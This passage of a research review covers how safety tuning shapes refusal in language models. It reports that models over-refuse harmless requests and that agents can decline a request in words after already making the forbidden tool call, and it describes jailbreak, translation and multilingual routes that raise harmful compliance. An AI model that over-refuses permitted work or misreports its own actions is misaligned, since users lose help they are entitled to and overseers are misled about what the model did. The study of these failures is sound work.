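Base models differ more on harder tests. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tuned 15 base models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on 200 safety demonstrations and 1,800 Alpaca examples. Fourteen then complied with 0% to 7% of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, and Gemma-2-2B complied with 16%. On the hard part of OR-Bench, however, the models answered between 25% and 74% of the harmless requests. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-70B complied with 3% and 2% of the harmful requests, but Llama-2-7B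 answered 74% of the harmless ones and Llama-3.1-70B only 29%.

In all seven model families that Si and colleagues tested, the larger models answered fewer of the harmless OR-Bench requests than the smaller ones. In Kim and Kim's results, however, Llama-3.1-70B answered more of the harmless requests than Llama-3.1-8B.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between models trained with Bianchi and colleagues' recipe, using 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B gave safe replies to 95% of harmful requests but answered only 34% of the OR-Bench requests, which are meant to be harmless. For LLaMA-3-8B, the figures were 93% and 59%. Language models wrote and checked the OR-Bench requests, so some may be less clearly harmless than XSTest's handwritten questions. Even so, two base models that refuse harmful requests at nearly the same rate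 can differ in which requests they treat as harmful.

### How refusal spreads to similar requests

Safety tuning changes weights that the model uses for every request, so training it to refuse one request can also change its reply to another. Lu and colleagues describe this with an approximation for a small training step on prompt x with first reply token y. The effect on another prompt, x′, is

Δ log p(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

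Here η is the learning rate, and G measures how far the model's prediction for x is from the target. K measures how much the two prompts' outputs depend on the same weights, and A converts the change in the model's raw scores into a change in log-probability. If K is large for a harmful request and a pseudo-harmful one, training the model to refuse the harmful request can also make it more likely to refuse the pseudo-harmful one.

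To test this, the researchers compared 25 harmful, 25 pseudo-harmful and 25 ordinary prompts while tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B. K was high between harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts and changed little during training, so safety tuning did not teach the model to separate them. Even for an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms, the probability of refusal rose to about 10%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers measured only the overall size of K, which doesn't show whether training on one prompt makes refusal of the other more or less likely.

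Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested the spread of refusal more directly by having GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to open it and retrieve documents legally. Before safety tuning, an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, a chat model with few refusals left, refused only 4% of these harmless requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When most of the training weight was on ordinary examples, it refused 71%, but only 45% after GPT-4o had reworded the requests to be much less like the originals. This is good evidence that refusal spreads most to harmless requests that closely resemble the training requests.

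### The effect of the refusal statement

The wording of the safe replies also matters. Kim and Kim kept the same 256 harmful requests and varied only the replies. They moved the refusal statement to the middle or end, removed either the statement or the rationale, and changed how specific the rationale was. For a request about making counterfeit money, the generic rationale was that "this kind of behavior" is illegal, and the request-specific one was that counterfeiting money is illegal.

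The table gives the share of XSTest's safe questions that each tuned model answered. The last column gives the highest rate at which any of the four models complied with harmful requests in either AdvBench or MaliciousInstruct.

| Safe replies used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Highest harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% | 3% |
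| Statement in the middle | 58% | 57% | 56% | 61% | 3% |
| Statement at the end | 60% | 60% | 54% | 61% | 4% |
| Statement only | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% | 6% |
| Generic rationale only | 66% | 69% | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| Request-specific rationale only | 80% | 83% | 72% | 72% | 8% |

Removing the refusal statement from the training data reduced over-refusal in all four models. Llama answered 39% of safe questions when trained on both the refusal statement and the rationale, 71% when trained on the rationale alone, and 80% when trained on request-specific rationales. In each case it complied with no more than 6% of harmful requests. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on full refusals apologized and said it could not help with anything potentially harmful, while the model trained on rationales alone gave instructions.

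A likely reason is that a stock apology can follow any request that looks risky, so the model can learn to predict it from a single alarming word. The model has to use more of the request to predict a sentence about counterfeiting money. Kim and Kim's analysis of Llama supports this. They blanked out one word of a prompt at a time to see which words most affected the model's uncertainty about how to begin its reply, and they labeled the results by hand. The model trained on full refusals relied mainly on a risky word in 61% of the XSTest questions they examined and on meaningful content in 9%. The model trained on rationales alone relied on meaningful content in 99%.

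Reply length doesn't explain the difference. When Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, the replies averaged 98 characters, close to the 89-character average for refusal statements. Models trained on these short rationales still answered 69% to 74% of the safe XSTest questions.

However, the scoring may exaggerate the benefit. The strict criteria count apologies and cautions as refusals, so training without them could raise the score partly by changing the wording of replies that were already helpful. Kim and Kim did not publish the looser judge's scores for the models trained on full refusals, so the size of this effect is unknown.

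Removing the statement may also slightly weaken safety. On MaliciousInstruct, compliance was 3% to 6% after training on rationales alone, compared with 0% to 3% when the statement was included. When GPT-5.1 was used to score the same replies, compliance was at most 2% in both cases.

The effect also appeared when the safety examples were given in the prompt, without any change to the weights. The base versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma answered 81%, 72% and 81% of the safe XSTest questions when the examples contained only rationales, and 52%, 49% and 63% when they contained both parts.

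### Neutral openings and trigger words

A repeated opening can increase over-refusal even if its wording is unrelated to refusal. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale and trained the four models again. Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen then answered 44%, 55%, 51% and 54% of the safe XSTest questions, 11 to 27 percentage points fewer than after training with the rationale alone. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, one of these models thanked the user, warned that pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber.

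The model probably learned to follow this opening with a warning. Models trained on full refusals produce their first tokens with near certainty, which fits this explanation. Adding the same prefix to the ordinary Alpaca answers would test it, because the opening would then no longer signal a warning.

Varying the refusal statement reduced over-refusal in some models, although it had also made Mistral comply with more AdvBench requests. With the 15 variants, Llama answered 55% of the safe XSTest questions, up from 39%, and Mistral answered 63%, up from 49%. Qwen improved by only 6 points, and Gemma did not improve.

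Kim and Kim then tested whether a model can learn to associate refusal with a particular word. They chose 256 harmful requests that contained "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot", about 51 for each word. Each version of the training data singled out one of these words. Replies to requests with that word began with a refusal statement, and all other replies contained only a rationale. They tested every model on 50 harmless requests for each word. The table gives the share answered, averaged over the four model families.

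| Word in the harmless request | No refusal statements in training | Statements attached to another word | Statements attached to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 78% | 76% | 63% |
| kill | 75% | 72% | 63% |
| money | 53% | 38% | 32% |
| steal | 56% | 49% | 33% |
| shoot | 85% | 82% | 71% |

Attaching refusal statements to "steal" reduced the answer rate for harmless "steal" requests from 56% to 33%, while attaching them to other words reduced it only to 49%. For "drug", almost all of the drop came from attaching the statements to that word. Every version used the same harmful requests and rationales, so this is strong evidence that attaching refusal statements to a word can make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests containing it.

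The effect sometimes extended beyond the chosen word. Kim and Kim describe compliance on the other words as largely unchanged, but models became much less likely to answer "money" requests, whichever word the refusal statements were attached to. Refusal statements therefore seem to make models more cautious in general as well as more sensitive to particular words.

### Reasoning before refusing

Another remedy keeps the refusal statement but trains the model to explain the request first. Si and colleagues did this by adding a short explanation to each of their 200 safety demonstrations, leaving the Alpaca examples unchanged. The base model wrote its own explanations in one version, and GPT-4 wrote them in the other. The table gives averages over the 15 base models.

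| Measure | No explanation | Base model's explanation | GPT-4's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe XSTest questions answered | 74% | 85% | 91% |
| Hard OR-Bench requests answered | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| Compliance on MaliciousInstruct | 3.8% | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| Compliance with unsafe XSTest questions | 3.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

GPT-4's explanations reduced over-refusal more than the base models' own explanations did, with a smaller loss of safety. This may be due to the content of the explanations as well as GPT-4's greater ability. The base models worked from five examples that neutrally described harmless requests. GPT-4's example gave a reason to handle an annoying pet safely and legally, followed by the refusal. GPT-4's replies therefore resemble those in which Kim and Kim put the refusal last.

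After training with GPT-4's explanations, base models still differed widely on OR-Bench, the hardest test, answering between 41% and 83% of the requests. That gap of 42 points compares with 49 without explanations. Si and colleagues conclude that larger models over-refuse less after this training, but their results mostly show that larger models improved more, rather than that they reached better final rates. On XSTest, Llama-3.1-70B improved by 19 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 14, but the larger model answered fewer of the questions (86% versus 92%).

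When Si and colleagues increased the share of Llama-2-7B's safety demonstrations that included an explanation, over-refusal fell. With no explanations, the model refused to say how to kill a Python process. With explanations in half of the demonstrations, it advised against killing the process and suggested a restart. With explanations in all of them, it identified the question as one about programming and named a command.

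Asking for reasoning only at test time had little effect on Kim and Kim's models. When Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step." to each prompt, the share of XSTest questions answered by models trained on full refusals changed by no more than 2 points. Si and colleagues had more success when they asked released chat models to explain the request before answering. The share of safe questions answered rose from 52% to 68% for the chat version of the first Gemma 7B model and from 87% to 93% for Llama-3.1-8B, with no rise in harmful compliance. The two studies used different instructions and different models, and it is unclear which difference matters more.

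### Adding harmless requests to the training data

Bianchi and colleagues' suspicion about missing examples suggests a simple remedy of adding pseudo-harmful requests with helpful answers to the training data. Lu and colleagues tried this with XSTest's 250 safe questions. They also tried using the same questions in a separate contrastive stage before safety tuning, to train the model to make its internal states for harmful and pseudo-harmful requests less alike. The table gives the share of OR-Bench requests answered.

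| Base model | Standard recipe | XSTest questions added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

Adding the questions helped only Qwen2.5-7B on this test. Even on XSTest, whose questions the models had seen in training, the gains were only 2 to 8 points. The contrastive stage worked better for all three models. It changed the share of safe replies to harmful requests by no more than 2 points in the two larger models and raised it from 72% to 81% in the smallest.

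The contrastive stage somewhat reduced other abilities. Scores on OpenBookQA, the elementary science test, fell by 3 to 6 points. A judge model preferred the two larger models' replies over those from the standard recipe about 46% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality.

Xue and colleagues had more success when they matched the added data closely to the harmful requests. They used 248 harmless versions of their training requests, written by GPT-4o, and compared them with about 22,000 Alpaca examples. The next table gives results for the uncensored Llama-3-8B, with refusals identified by phrase matching.

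| Measure | Before safety tuning | Refusals with Alpaca | Refusals with matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard OR-Bench requests refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Compliance on SORRY-Bench | 86% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The small matched set prevented far more over-refusal than the large general one, but harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by almost 7 points. An uncensored Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar trade-off, with OR-Bench refusals falling from 99.6% to 52% and SORRY-Bench compliance rising from 0.5% to 4.9%.

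Matching worked only when it was close. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched requests with looser rewordings, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 55–60%, and SORRY-Bench compliance fell to about 4%. Lu and colleagues' XSTest questions were not written to match their harmful training requests, which may explain why adding them helped so little.

The comparison with Alpaca probably exaggerates the benefit. A model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems is much more cautious than any model Bianchi and colleagues reported with a similar amount of Alpaca data. Xue and colleagues weighted the refusals and the harmless examples separately in the loss, so having many harmless examples did not necessarily dilute the refusals. Their starting models had also been instruction-tuned, so the exact rates may not apply to base models.

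*FalseReject* (2025) provides 16,000 harmless requests that seem harmful, in 44 categories, with replies that reason about the context. It reports that training on this data substantially reduced over-refusal in models that do not reason before answering, without harming their general language abilities.

### Adding more safety demonstrations

Adding more safety demonstrations without also adding harmless requests makes over-refusal worse. Kim and Kim increased their safety set from 256 to 2,048 examples while keeping the Alpaca examples at 1,024. The table shows the change in the share of safe XSTest questions answered for each kind of reply.

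| Base model | Statement only | Statement, then rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 16% | 39% → 35% | 71% → 70% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 56% → 41% | 49% → 43% | 75% → 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% → 40% | 44% → 42% | 68% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% → 20% | 37% → 34% | 65% → 54% |

Over-refusal increased most when the safety replies contained only a refusal statement. After training on the larger set of these replies, Llama answered only 16% of the safe questions, although it had already complied with only 3% of AdvBench's harmful requests after training on the smaller set. Rationales limited the increase but did not always prevent it. Qwen's compliance with safe questions fell 11 points even when it was trained on rationales alone. The larger sets also raised the share of safety demonstrations in the training data from 20% to 67%. Adding ordinary examples in proportion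 might reduce over-refusal.

### Corrections after training

Some methods reduce over-refusal in a model that has already been safety-tuned. Kim and Kim applied SCANS, which adjusts a model's activations as it runs, to the Llama model trained on full refusals. The model then answered 52% of safe XSTest questions, up from 39%, with no increase in harmful compliance. Training the model on rationales alone gave a higher rate, 71%. Combining SCANS with request-specific rationales gave 84%, with 5% compliance on both AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

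The same method reduced safety more in Lu and colleagues' tests. LLaMA-3-8B answered 86% of OR-Bench requests, up from 59%, but its rate of safe replies to harmful requests fell from 93% to 88%. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found a similar trade-off with methods such as rephrasing a request or telling the model to ignore a particular word. The methods most effective at getting harmless requests answered could also reduce refusal of unsafe ones, especially in older models.

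## Harder requests, other phrasings and other tasks

Tuned models refuse most reliably when a request resembles their training data. Kim and Kim trained their models on harmful commands from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, and AdvBench also consists of plain commands. A refusal rate of 98% or 99% on AdvBench is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse harmful questions, disguised requests, requests in other languages or requests to take actions. Models often comply more with such requests, and models that behave alike on the easy tests can differ widely on these.

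### Questions, commands and opinions

Bianchi and colleagues tested the effect of phrasing with three versions of their safety data: the original questions, those questions rewritten as commands, and a half-and-half mixture. They added each version to the same Alpaca instructions and scored the tuned models' replies with their harmfulness classifier. The models trained on questions had low harmfulness scores overall but complied with malicious commands more often than the models trained on commands or on the mixture.

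Alpaca may explain part of this result. Its commands nearly always get an answer, so when every safety demonstration is a question, a model can learn to treat the command form as a sign to comply. The rewriting also changed more than the grammar of some requests. One example that the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo turned a question about how to kill people into a request for a poem on the subject. The commands may therefore have covered more kinds of writing than the questions, which could have helped as much as the change of form.

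The researchers turned 178 instructions based on hate speech and 40 on controversial topics into questions beginning "Do you think that". Every model gave safer replies to the questions than to the instructions. The model tuned on Alpaca alone rejected hateful claims when asked for its opinion but argued for them when told to, and the safety-tuned models showed a similar gap.

An opinion question is an easier test because the model only has to disagree with a hateful claim, not refuse a task. Still, the result shows that a model's stated views are poor evidence of what it will refuse to write. Bianchi and colleagues caution that these questions all start with the same phrase, so other wordings might give different results. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) summarizes a later text-only benchmark in which models' words and actions were inconsistent in more than 30% of cases, and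 training on one had little effect on the other.

Smaller wording changes have less effect on average, but they can alter the reply to a particular request. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned harmful requests into templates with blanks, paraphrased each template twice and filled the blanks in several ways. Paraphrasing plain HarmBench requests did not consistently raise compliance. Paraphrasing more elaborate requests from another dataset raised compliance in all seven models, but by at most 3.7 percentage points. The words in the blanks had a larger effect. Between 60% and 100% of unsafe answers came from templates that a model refused with some fillings and answered with others. Testing only one filling per template would have missed about half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer.

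### Four harder benchmarks

Kim and Kim also tested their tuned models on requests from HarmBench, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and SORRY-Bench. WildJailbreak mixes direct requests with adversarial ones, and SORRY-Bench covers many types of unsafe request in varied wording. The table gives harmful compliance rates after training on 256 full refusals, each with a statement and a rationale.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Spread | Odds ratio |
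|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2.0 |
| HarmBench | 25% | 21% | 18% | 19% | 7 points | 1.5 |
| JailbreakBench | 11% | 6% | 4% | 5% | 7 points | 3.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 19% | 16% | 14% | 19% | 5 points | 1.4 |
| SORRY-Bench | 27% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8 points | 1.6 |
| Average of the four harder tests | 21% | 16% | 14% | 16% | 7 points | 1.6 |

The models comply with roughly one in six of the harder requests, about ten times their rate on AdvBench. Disguised wording may be only part of the reason, since HarmBench's full set also includes requests on subjects far from the burglary and poisoning in the training data, such as copyright.

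The spread grows from 1 point on AdvBench to between 5 and 8 points on the harder tests, as a floor effect would predict, but the odds ratio is lower than on AdvBench in three of the four. The exception is JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests, so its 7-point spread is about seven replies. The AdvBench ratio is also very rough because the rates are rounded to 1% and 2%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from just above 1 to about 4.

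The floor effect therefore made the models look more alike than they are, but the difference it hid was not large. The safest model complied with 14% of the harder requests and the least safe with 21%. If the odds ratio were 19, as in the earlier invented example, the least safe would have complied with about 76%. Some of the difference between the models is probably real, because Gemma has the lowest rate on all four tests and Llama has the highest or ties for it. The easy tests would not have predicted this order, since Gemma had the highest compliance of the four models on MaliciousInstruct.

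These results are good evidence that the tuned models are similar on harder requests, but not that tuning made them similar, because the untuned models' rates are missing here too. The odds ratio of 1.4 on WildJailbreak matches the one Nguyen and colleagues found among three untuned base models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, so the similarity there may come from pretraining.

The models differ more after training on safety replies that contain only a refusal statement. The next table gives the results of that training for the same requests and base models.

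| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Spread | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 4 points | 5.2 |
| HarmBench | 31% | 32% | 25% | 19% | 13 points | 2.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 13% | 14% | 2% | 4% | 12 points | 8.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 24% | 33% | 14% | 16% | 19 points | 3.0 |
| SORRY-Bench | 30% | 30% | 21% | 19% | 11 points | 1.8 |
| Average of the four harder tests | 25% | 27% | 16% | 15% | 12 points | 2.1 |

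On AdvBench, all four models still refuse at least 95% of requests, but Mistral complies with 33% of the WildJailbreak requests and Gemma with 14%. Adding rationales to the training replies lowers Mistral's average compliance on the harder tests from 27% to 16% but barely changes Qwen's. After training on rationales alone, the averages range from 13% to 20%, much the same as with full refusals. The rationales, rather than the stock apologies, seem to keep compliance rates similar across these base models on harder requests.

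### Other languages

Bianchi and colleagues' demonstrations and the tests Kim and Kim used are in English. Whether a model trained to refuse in English also refuses in another language could depend on how much of that language was in its pretraining data, which differs between base models. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out that separating the effects of pretraining and safety tuning would require controlled comparisons of the language coverage of both.

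*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports a related experiment on two Llama chat models, with 8 and 70 billion weights. Other developers had already removed the models' refusal directions, so both complied with most harmful requests. The researchers trained them with DPO on 2,889 English examples, each pairing a refusal with a harmful answer, and tested them on 1,400 requests in each of 12 European languages. The table shows how compliance changed.

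| Language of the request | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7% → 0.9% | 81.1% → 0.1% |
| German | 26.2% → 1.7% | 49.8% → 1.4% |
| Polish | 79.0% → 2.0% | 88.9% → 2.1% |
| Latvian | 53.9% → 6.2% | 57.3% → 7.5% |
| Slovak | 62.1% → 3.6% | 72.1% → 13.5% |
| Slovenian | 58.2% → 2.1% | 73.3% → 19.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 59.4% → 2.5% | 67.9% → 5.1% |

English refusals transferred well overall, but testing only in English would not have revealed the gap in Slovenian. The larger model complied less often than the smaller one in English, but more than nine times as often in Slovenian. Training on all 12 languages lowered its Slovenian compliance rate to 1.5%. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English data are not enough, and their 70B results support this. But the 8B model did slightly better on average when trained on English alone than on all 12 languages (2.5% versus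 3.5%), even though the multilingual set was 12 times as large.

The experiment is limited evidence about base models because both Llama models had been through Meta's safety training, and removing a refusal direction may not erase everything they learned from it. The two models may also differ in more than size, because the smaller model's download link leads to NeuralDaredevil, a model that another developer tuned separately.

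Released chat models also differ in ways that English requests don't reveal. Neuwinger and colleagues tested them on 200 HarmBench requests in English and in translation, using 60 languages in all. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the Allen Institute's Olmo-3.1-32B and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus-v1.5-8B all complied with 0% of the English requests. They complied with 0.4%, 13.7% and 1.9% of the translated ones, respectively. Translation lowered compliance for Llama-3.3-70B, from 13.0% to 5.3%.

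The researchers then trained four smaller chat models on the same multilingual mixture of refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, first with SFT and then with DPO. The table gives compliance on the multilingual HarmBench requests.

| Chat model | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
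| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Spread | 19.2 points | 2.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Odds ratio | 11.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

Both the spread and the odds ratio fell, so the models did become more alike on these requests. Starting from the base version also made little difference for Apertus-8B, which complied with 3.3% of requests after the same SFT. The gains extended to languages absent from the training data.

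However, this was not a small dataset, as the training prompts came from a corpus of more than a million. The researchers generated the test prompts with the same template method, so these probably resembled the training prompts. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual toxicity test by other researchers, SFT worsened the scores of three of the four chat models and left the fourth unchanged. DPO then improved all four, but two still scored worse than before training.

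Work on models' internal states suggests why refusal transfers unevenly. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that removing a refusal direction derived from English prompts also weakened refusal in the other languages it tested. Models therefore seem to use much the same refusal mechanism across languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili usually produced less than 10% of the refusal signal that the same prompts produced in English. Both findings can be true, because a model can have a shared refusal mechanism even if requests in some languages barely activate it.

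### Translation, classification and code

A model that refuses to write a hateful sentence may still translate one. In *Multitask Mayhem*, Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) tested this with 205 harmful prompts, about 50 each for writing text, writing code, translating and classifying. They tuned GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B separately on 1,000 harmless examples of summarization, code, translation or classification.

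The researchers repeated the tuning twice, once adding 200 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety demonstrations and once adding a similar amount of data from their own MultiTaskBench, which contains harmful requests for all four tasks. Each cell below gives a model's average compliance across its four tuned versions, first without safety data, then with Bianchi and colleagues' demonstrations, then with MultiTaskBench data.

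| Harmful task | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text | 2% → 1% → 0% | 0% → 0% → 0% | 1% → 0% → 0% |
| Writing code | 19% → 3% → 2% | 7% → 2% → 1% | 47% → 18% → 4% |
| Translation | 93% → 53% → 6% | 9% → 9% → 2% | 77% → 53% → 9% |
| Classification | 63% → 13% → 6% | 42% → 18% → 6% | 85% → 43% → 9% |

With Bianchi and colleagues' examples, all three models complied with at most 1% of harmful writing requests, but they complied with between 9% and 53% of translation requests. These general examples still lowered compliance on most other tasks, sometimes by a lot. Examples matched to the tasks lowered it much more and made the three models' compliance rates more similar.

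Llama did much worse on translation than its average suggests. When the researchers tuned it on harmless translations, it complied with 98% of harmful translation requests, and adding the 200 general demonstrations left that rate at 98%. MultiTaskBench reduced it to 35%. Each harmless translation teaches the model to translate whatever it receives, and examples of refusing to write something harmful do little to counter that. Zhang and colleagues describe other methods based on a similar idea, including one that rewrites safety data in the format of the task data.

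Jan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge only whether a model answered. Many of their translation and classification prompts came from collections of hateful or biased sentences. Translating or labeling such a sentence can be legitimate, for example in content moderation, so not every answer is a safety failure. The three models also began with different safety training, and Llama was tuned for one pass while the other two were tuned for five, so the differences between them can't be attributed to their base models.

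### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Models that can use tools raise a further problem, because they can do harm without writing anything harmful. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five chat models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first in ordinary chat and then with tools such as one for changing a student's grade. Fixed rules marked a tool call as unsafe if, for instance, it asked for protected data or skipped a required approval. The researchers then calculated

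D = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

Because D counts only requests that the model refused in chat, a low chat refusal rate doesn't automatically raise it.

| Chat model | Refused in chat | D |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 44% | 29% |

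Llama and Qwen refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go on to make an unsafe tool call. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

Unlike the chat version of a request, the tool version named particular tools, which may have encouraged their use. When the system prompt contained a safety reminder, D fell from 63% to 39% for Qwen and from 25% to 3% for Gemma, compared with a neutral prompt.

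The refusal direction explains part of the gap. Its activation was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activation predicted unsafe calls fairly well. Restoring the activation to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

A model can even refuse a request and carry out the forbidden action in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found that all six did this. It still happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs when the system prompt included a safety reminder. The researchers scored the model's final message, so in these runs the model had made the forbidden tool call before it declined.

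These agent studies show that models with similar refusal rates in chat can act very differently as agents. Because they tested released models rather than base models tuned on one small dataset, they don't show how much of the difference comes from pretraining. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that tools also weakened refusal in models that process images. The paper attributes this partly to the harmful request becoming less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the original request and image just before the final reply restored some of the lost refusals.

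## Whether models that refuse equally stay equal under further training

Developers often keep training a model after teaching it to refuse, for example to make it more helpful or better at mathematics. This can weaken refusal even if the new data contain nothing harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more harmful replies after training on ordinary instructions from Alpaca or Dolly. Two models that refused equally often before such training could refuse at different rates after it. The clearest evidence comes from models with nearly identical pretraining and a large SFT dataset, so it applies only indirectly to base models tuned on a few hundred safety demonstrations.

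### Six versions of one base model

The experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently* began with an early version of Olmo-2-1B, saved after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. The researchers made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already seen. The copies differed only in the content of this final window:

- educational web pages (the "web-text" model)
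- web pages chosen with a different quality filter, from a dataset called DCLM
- writing about how AI systems should behave, such as guidelines for models and surveys of people's values
- harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and critiques or revisions of those drafts (the "safety-text" model)
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

All six then went through the same SFT on 100,000 instruction examples, some of them refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs of replies from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which AI models rated the replies. The researchers ran both stages with three random seeds. The SFT set was nearly 80 times the size of Kim and Kim's whole mixture, so the experiment tests what happens to matched refusal rates, not the effect of a small dataset.

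After SFT, the web-text and safety-text models were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability, and all six models were within a few points. None of the other five differed significantly from the safety-text model in refusal, although a test with three seeds could easily miss a small difference.

### Measuring refusal erosion

Refusal erosion is the drop in refusal rate caused by a later training stage. For DPO, it is

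E = R(after SFT) − R(after DPO)

where R is the refusal rate on harmful requests. This separates how much refusal a model starts with from how much it loses. The web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests after SFT and lost 32.2 points during DPO, which left it at about 57.3%. The safety-text model started slightly lower, at 88.2%, but lost only 24.0 points and ended at about 64.2%. The table gives the erosion on each test in percentage points.

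| Test | Web text | Safety text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe XSTest questions | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The difference of 8.2 points had a standard deviation of only 0.9 across seeds, so it is unlikely to be chance. The log-odds of refusing also fell more for the web-text model (about 1.8) than for the safety-text model (about 1.4), so the difference doesn't come from measuring in percentage points. Both models still complied with more than 10% of the requests after SFT, so a floor effect doesn't easily explain why they looked alike at that stage.

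The researchers identified refusals by phrase matching and checked the labels against WildGuard's. The two methods agreed on 97% to 99% of replies and gave similar results.

In a check on one seed, DPO changed the weights of both models by about 0.17% per layer, so a smaller weight change doesn't explain why the safety-text model kept its refusals. A measurement of the refusal direction didn't clearly separate the models either, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

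Other final windows protected refusal less consistently than safety text. Mathematics and the DCLM pages did not help. Writing about AI behavior helped slightly on two tests but hurt on BeaverTails. It contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, so exposure to refusal phrases probably does not explain why safety text helped. Synthetic educational text helped on XSTest and BeaverTails, and after DPO the model trained on it did not differ significantly from the safety-text model in overall refusal, so safety text may not be the only kind of text that protects refusal.

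Extra pretraining also seems to help a little, regardless of its content. A copy that went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT lost 37.8 points of refusal during DPO, 5.6 more than the web-text model.

### The order and amount of safety text

Safety text limited the loss of refusal only when it came after the DCLM pages. The researchers trained two more models on both the DCLM pages and the safety text, in opposite orders. The model trained on safety text last lost 2.6 points of refusal on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest. The model trained on it first lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, much like the web-text model. Because both models were trained on the same data, this is strong evidence that order matters in this setting.

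The effect also fades when the final window is a smaller share of pretraining. The researchers repeated the comparison with later Olmo checkpoints, keeping the window at 500 million tokens.

| Tokens before the final window | Size of the window relative to them | Reduction in erosion from safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4,001 billion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

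(The first figure is 9.1 instead of 8.2 because this comparison includes test prompts that overlap with the safety text.)

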